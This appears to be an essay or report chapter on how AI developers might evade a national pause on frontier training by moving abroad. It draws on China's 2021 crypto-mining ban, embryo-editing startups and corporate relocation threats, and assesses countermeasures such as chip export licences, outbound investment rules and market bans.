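If American cloud companies turn a startup away, it can try one in Abu Dhabi. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means moving money, equipment, staff or legal residence to a place with looser rules. A pause is meant to prevent dangers that cross borders, so a government gains little if a forbidden training run finishes in another country.

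### What can move, and how fast

| What moves | Typical time | What the home government can still act on |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model | Minutes | Very little once a copy is abroad |
| Work on rented foreign computers | At once | The users, who are still at home |
| Money | Days | Its own citizens, funds and banks |
| Legal residence | Weeks | Staff, chips and customers that stay behind |
| Chips | Weeks | The seller, and future deliveries |
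| Staff | Months | Its own citizens, if the law follows them |
| Data centres and power supply | Years | Exports of equipment for the new site |

The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which a business connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in under 15 minutes. Ten thousand H100 chips fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, so two large cargo planes could carry them. But the owner would need an export licence and a building with enough power and cooling, which would take years to build if the host country had none to spare.

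A company can change its legal residence quickly because little has to move. If it reincorporates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) but keeps its engineers in San Francisco, investigators can still visit the office. They can also reach engineers who log in to foreign chips from inside the country. A pause law can forbid anyone in the country to direct a covered training run anywhere in the world, and payments to a foreign cloud company would normally show up in bank records. The government loses most of its power only when the people, chips and customers are all abroad.

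### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment, because it suddenly prohibited a large, profitable use of computing. Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to guess a number, and the network pays whoever finds it first. The network's total computing power, or hashrate, is measured in exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second.

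Chinese bitcoin miners had begun leaving the country before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of world mining fell from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021. Miners were also used to moving, since many took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 per cent within one season.

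Chinese authorities closed the country's bitcoin mines in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that world hashrate fell 38 per cent that month, and that the mining pools that share data with Cambridge University recorded no activity in China in July or August. The United States and Kazakhstan gained most. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that hashrate had almost recovered by December, although some of the recovery came from new machines.

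| Share of world Bitcoin mining | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | about 1.6% |

China's recorded share jumped from zero to 22.3 per cent in September 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many never stopped, and at first used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. They also avoided detection by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites.

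Mining in China later grew again because of cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some provinces, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. In December 2025 a chip executive claimed that a new crackdown in Xinjiang had removed about 100 exahashes a second of mining capacity, but TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at around 20. Five years after the ban, China still ranked third in the world for mining. The mid-2026 figures in the table come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Philpot works for a mining company and uses a different method from Cambridge's.

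China's share has therefore fallen by about three-quarters since just before the ban, but its total has grown, from the roughly 70 exahashes a second that Cambridge's figures imply for early 2021 to Philpot's estimate of 115 for mid-2026. Newer machines use far less electricity for each guess, so the industry may still be physically smaller. An AI pause with a fixed compute threshold would have the same problem, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing stock of chips can still be enough for a forbidden run.

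The Chinese government worried about the country's financial stability and energy use, so it had no reason to mind when miners left. Host countries did not always welcome them. Kazakhstan had repeated power cuts, raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones, and by 2026 it was no longer among the top ten mining countries.

### How far AI training resembles mining

Like a cryptocurrency miner, an AI developer needs chips and cheap electricity, and can send the result anywhere over the internet. But mining machines work independently, so a miner can hide a hundred small sites and each will earn money. An AI training run of 10^25 FLOP would take ten months at a site with 1,000 H100s, and linking many such sites is slower than running the same number of chips in one place.

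AI sites also cost much more to replace. The investment firm CoinShares estimates that a mining site costs roughly $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt and an AI site $8 million to $15 million, as quoted by Frances in *Bitcoin News Today*. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts, so the building to house them would cost $110 million to $210 million, compared with $10 million to $14 million for a mine of the same power. Mines can also shut down whenever electricity runs short, whereas most AI work needs a steady supply.

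A few companies make most mining machines too, but in 2021 they could sell to almost anyone. The best AI chips mostly come from American designers and need an American licence to be exported to many countries. A mine can run with electricians and technicians, while a frontier training run depends on specialists who are hard to replace. The Bitcoin network pays a machine anywhere in the world if it finds the number, but an AI company has to find customers, and governments can forbid those customers to buy.

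These differences should make AI training harder to move than mining, at least at the frontier, but they may shrink as miners convert their sites. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing. The UAE and Oman each have about 3 per cent of world mining, so a developer moving to the Gulf might find a site that already has a large power connection. It would still have to pay for cooling and networks.

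### Embryo-editing companies

American law forbids making babies from gene-edited human embryos but allows laboratory research on them. The San Francisco biotechnology startup Preventive has been working towards the birth of an edited child, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetically engineered babies are banned*. Preventive's investors include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its executives said privately that they had found an interested couple.

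One of the Journal's reporters told KQED that Preventive was exploring other places to do the research, possibly the UAE, where embryo editing is legal. But in September 2026, NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* still described Preventive as a San Francisco company. Its competitor Origin Genomics was testing gene editors on donated embryos in New York. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, Origin's founder started it after her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March over a dispute between its founders.

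The companies have good reason to stay for now, because they can do the early research legally near their investors and scientists. They may need to go abroad only for the forbidden step. A New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, did this in a related field. His team replaced the faulty mitochondria in a patient's egg, a technique American regulators had not approved, then sent the embryo to Mexico for the pregnancy. The baby was born in April 2016, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not write to Zhang about it until August 2017.

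An AI company could divide its work in the same way by preparing the data and code at home, renting foreign chips for three months and bringing back the finished model. A pause law should therefore cover both preparation for a forbidden training run abroad and use of the resulting model at home.

### Threats to leave Europe and California

AI companies have repeatedly threatened to leave places that regulate them, but have mostly stayed. In May 2023 Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models.

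Companies have been more willing to withhold products. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for nearly four months in 2023 because of questions about privacy. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new image-reading Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and the licence for Llama 4 in 2025 still excluded European developers. Neither company had to move a laboratory to do this, and both kept training their models in the same places as before.

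OpenAI gave California legislators a similar warning in August 2024, saying that the SB 1047 safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving their headquarters. The governor vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's prediction was never tested. A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

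In May 2020, a Californian county ordered Tesla to keep its factory closed because of COVID-19, and Elon Musk announced that he would immediately move the company's headquarters out of the state. Tesla moved its legal headquarters to Texas in December 2021, but it kept the factory and opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California, in 2023.

This suggests that an enforcer should discount threats to leave but not ignore them. Those AI laws added paperwork and risk, while a long pause would prohibit the work these companies exist to do.

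### What research on pollution and tax finds

Economists who study whether strict pollution rules drive factories abroad usually find that some activity moves but most stays. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that in American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986, imports grew most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. For the average industry, though, the rules explained only about 10 per cent of the growth in trade. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that American multinationals covered by stricter clean-air rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. In 2019 Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had pushed manufacturing abroad, though the EU had given exposed industries many free permits.

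Companies can move profits abroad much more easily than factories. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015, largely through internal prices, loans and the ownership of patents. A pause law that applied only to companies with their legal home in the country would give them a similar reason to move that legal home abroad.

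Researchers fall somewhere in between. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva studied how top inventors in eight rich countries responded to top tax rates. If inventors kept 10 per cent less of their income after tax, the number of top inventors working in their own country fell by about 0.3 per cent, and the number of foreign ones by about 10 per cent. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the country.

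These studies measure responses to moderate costs. A pause would stop the work altogether, so they probably understate how much frontier AI work companies and researchers would try to move abroad. The mining ban was total, but the equipment was unusually easy to move, so it probably overstates the flight. That leaves a wide range, and the outcome for AI would depend largely on how long the pause lasted and what the government did to stop people leaving.

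### Countermeasures, tested on a move to Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American startup with 60 researchers moves to Abu Dhabi to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold in the Sanders bill. It rents 10,000 H100s from a local data centre for three months, which costs about $53 million at $2.50 per chip per hour.

Export controls would not stop this startup directly, because the chips are already there. The United States has required licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf since 2023, and it has granted some large ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. With its full allocation, either company could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four days.

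But a foreign data centre that wants the next generation of chips needs continued approval from the US government. The Commerce Department could license chips only to buyers that refuse all training above the threshold, for any customer, and let inspectors check. Abu Dhabi would probably rather lose one startup than its chip supply. This works best if the US government writes the condition into licences before a pause begins, while it still has something to offer. Chinese chips could eventually weaken the threat of withholding supply by giving buyers an alternative.

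S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill to halt data-centre construction, has a much blunter export clause. It would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. Those laws cover federal review of AI products, protection for workers, local consent to data centres, union jobs and an end to subsidies. The UAE would fail because it does not allow trade unions, but nearly every American ally would fail too. So would a country that copied the moratorium word for word, and the United States itself on the moratorium's first day, because both would have stopped construction without passing the other laws.

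The clause would cut off new chips for the company that rents chips to the startup, and its ban on transfers within a country might stop that company from buying used ones. It would not clearly stop the company from renting out the chips it already had. A near-total embargo would also remove the reward for cooperating. For a pause, a more sensible test would be whether a country prohibits the same training and admits inspectors.

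Controls on remote access apply to companies that rent chips rather than buy them. The Commerce Department's November rule covers only customers from China and other listed countries, so it would not apply to an American startup in Abu Dhabi. A pause law could extend the rule's licence requirement to any customer planning a covered run. American cloud companies with sites in the Gulf would have to comply. A local cloud company might not comply, but it would risk losing its chip licences.

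American rules that restrict investment abroad already use compute thresholds. Since January 2025 the Treasury has prohibited Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must report deals involving systems above 10^23. An American parent company must take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign subsidiary it controls from making a prohibited deal. Congress put the rules into statute in December 2025 and extended them to several more countries, including Russia and Iran, but not to any Arab Gulf state.

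Extending these rules worldwide would be fairly simple, since the definitions already exist. It would cut off the startup's American venture investors, although the current rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares. It would do little to stop funding from the Gulf, where Abu Dhabi's state funds control well over a trillion dollars and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has already invested in OpenAI and xAI. Investment rules would therefore hurt a startup that moved to a poor country much more than one that moved to Abu Dhabi.

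A country can also restrict what its people do abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. But Gerald Yin, who founded a Chinese maker of chip-making equipment, had given up his American citizenship by 2025.

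A case from the Gulf shows how slow this kind of enforcement can be. Three former members of the American military or intelligence agencies helped run hacking operations for a company in the UAE between 2016 and 2019, without the licence American law required. They settled the charges only in September 2021, agreeing to pay almost $1.7 million between them and accept limits on their future work. A three-month training run would have ended long before such a settlement. The threat of prosecution would still deter many Americans who hoped to go home, but it would not apply to the startup's foreign researchers once they had left the United States, unless they were permanent residents.

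The United States taxes wealthy people who renounce their citizenship as if they had sold everything they own. A founder with $21 billion of shares that cost almost nothing would owe more than $4 billion.

American tax law has a similar rule for companies. Since 2004 it has generally treated a company that moves its legal home abroad as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80 per cent of it, unless it does substantial business in the new country. A pause law could use the same ownership test without that exception, which would exempt a startup that had really moved its laboratory.

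The last countermeasure is to deny the startup its customers. The UAE has only about 11 million people, so a company hoping to earn billions from its model would need buyers in America, Europe or Asia. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that a company can switch off a model worldwide within hours, and the European Commission can order a model off its market. If many countries refused products from forbidden training runs, investors would have much less reason to fund the runs. A boycott would not deter a startup whose buyer was the host government, or one that planned to let anyone download its model.

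None of these measures would stop the startup on its own, and most would take effect after the run had finished. The best chance of stopping it in time is a condition in the landlord's chip licence, backed by an agreement with the UAE. Few other governments are in such a strong position. If France or Britain paused alone, it could prosecute its citizens and refuse the startup's products, but it could not cut off Abu Dhabi's supply of Nvidia chips.

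### Does a pause push AI to less careful places?

In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would increase the danger from AI, partly because the work would move elsewhere. She thought a realistic pause would leave out some important countries, because each would gain so much by staying outside. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would emigrate or work remotely for foreign laboratories, with encouragement from countries outside the pause. As those countries caught up, the pausing governments would come under pressure to end the pause abruptly, which could make progress faster and harder to control than if they had never paused.

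The mining ban gives this argument some support. Research cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint, after many miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. AI laboratories that moved to the Gulf would likewise leave behind American whistleblower laws and most of the independent groups that test frontier models.

The main reply is that nobody can train a frontier model without chips, and very few companies can supply what is needed to make them. The three Berkeley professors who wrote in Mint note that even ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors in its machines. They estimate that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond today's frontier. Barnett recommends keeping this supply chain narrow and selling chip-making equipment only to countries likely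 to accept inspections. He would also have small buyers rent chips remotely, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres.

This is a good answer to the fear that a displaced laboratory would take the lead, but it is less convincing for the startup in Abu Dhabi, which needs only 10,000 chips to exceed the threshold in the Sanders bill. Barnett himself warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, even though most chips are still in American data centres. He also points out that limits on AI research would be harder to enforce if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

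A second reply is that how many developers leave depends on how strict the limit is. If it were set only slightly below the level thought dangerous, developers could do a lot of legal work at home, and few would have a reason to leave. A very low limit would drive away many more projects and cost little to break. But the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, so a long pause would gradually lose the advantage of a high limit.

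Agreements among allies could close off many destinations. The Netherlands and Japan put their own controls on chip-making equipment into force in 2023, within a year of the American rules of October 2022, although their companies stood to lose sales. Barnett thinks a wider deal could start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. That would become harder if AI development spread to more countries or if more states stopped following either power. According to the findings in S. 4214, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition.

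Belrose's argument combines two problems that need different remedies. American companies and researchers might move abroad, which a government can limit with chip licences, laws that apply to its citizens abroad and control over its own market. Existing foreign developers, most obviously those in China, might continue their work, and none of those measures would stop them. Chinese companies would slow down somewhat without new American models and papers to learn from, but their best open models are only months behind, so they could well take the lead during a two-year pause.

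A short pause avoids most of both problems. In six months a company could rent foreign chips but could hardly build a large data centre, and few researchers would move their families abroad for work that would soon be legal again at home. Over several years, companies could build the data centres, staff could settle abroad and host governments could come to depend on the industry. A government planning a long pause would therefore need agreements with the likely host countries before the pause began, starting with those that already have tens of thousands of advanced chips.
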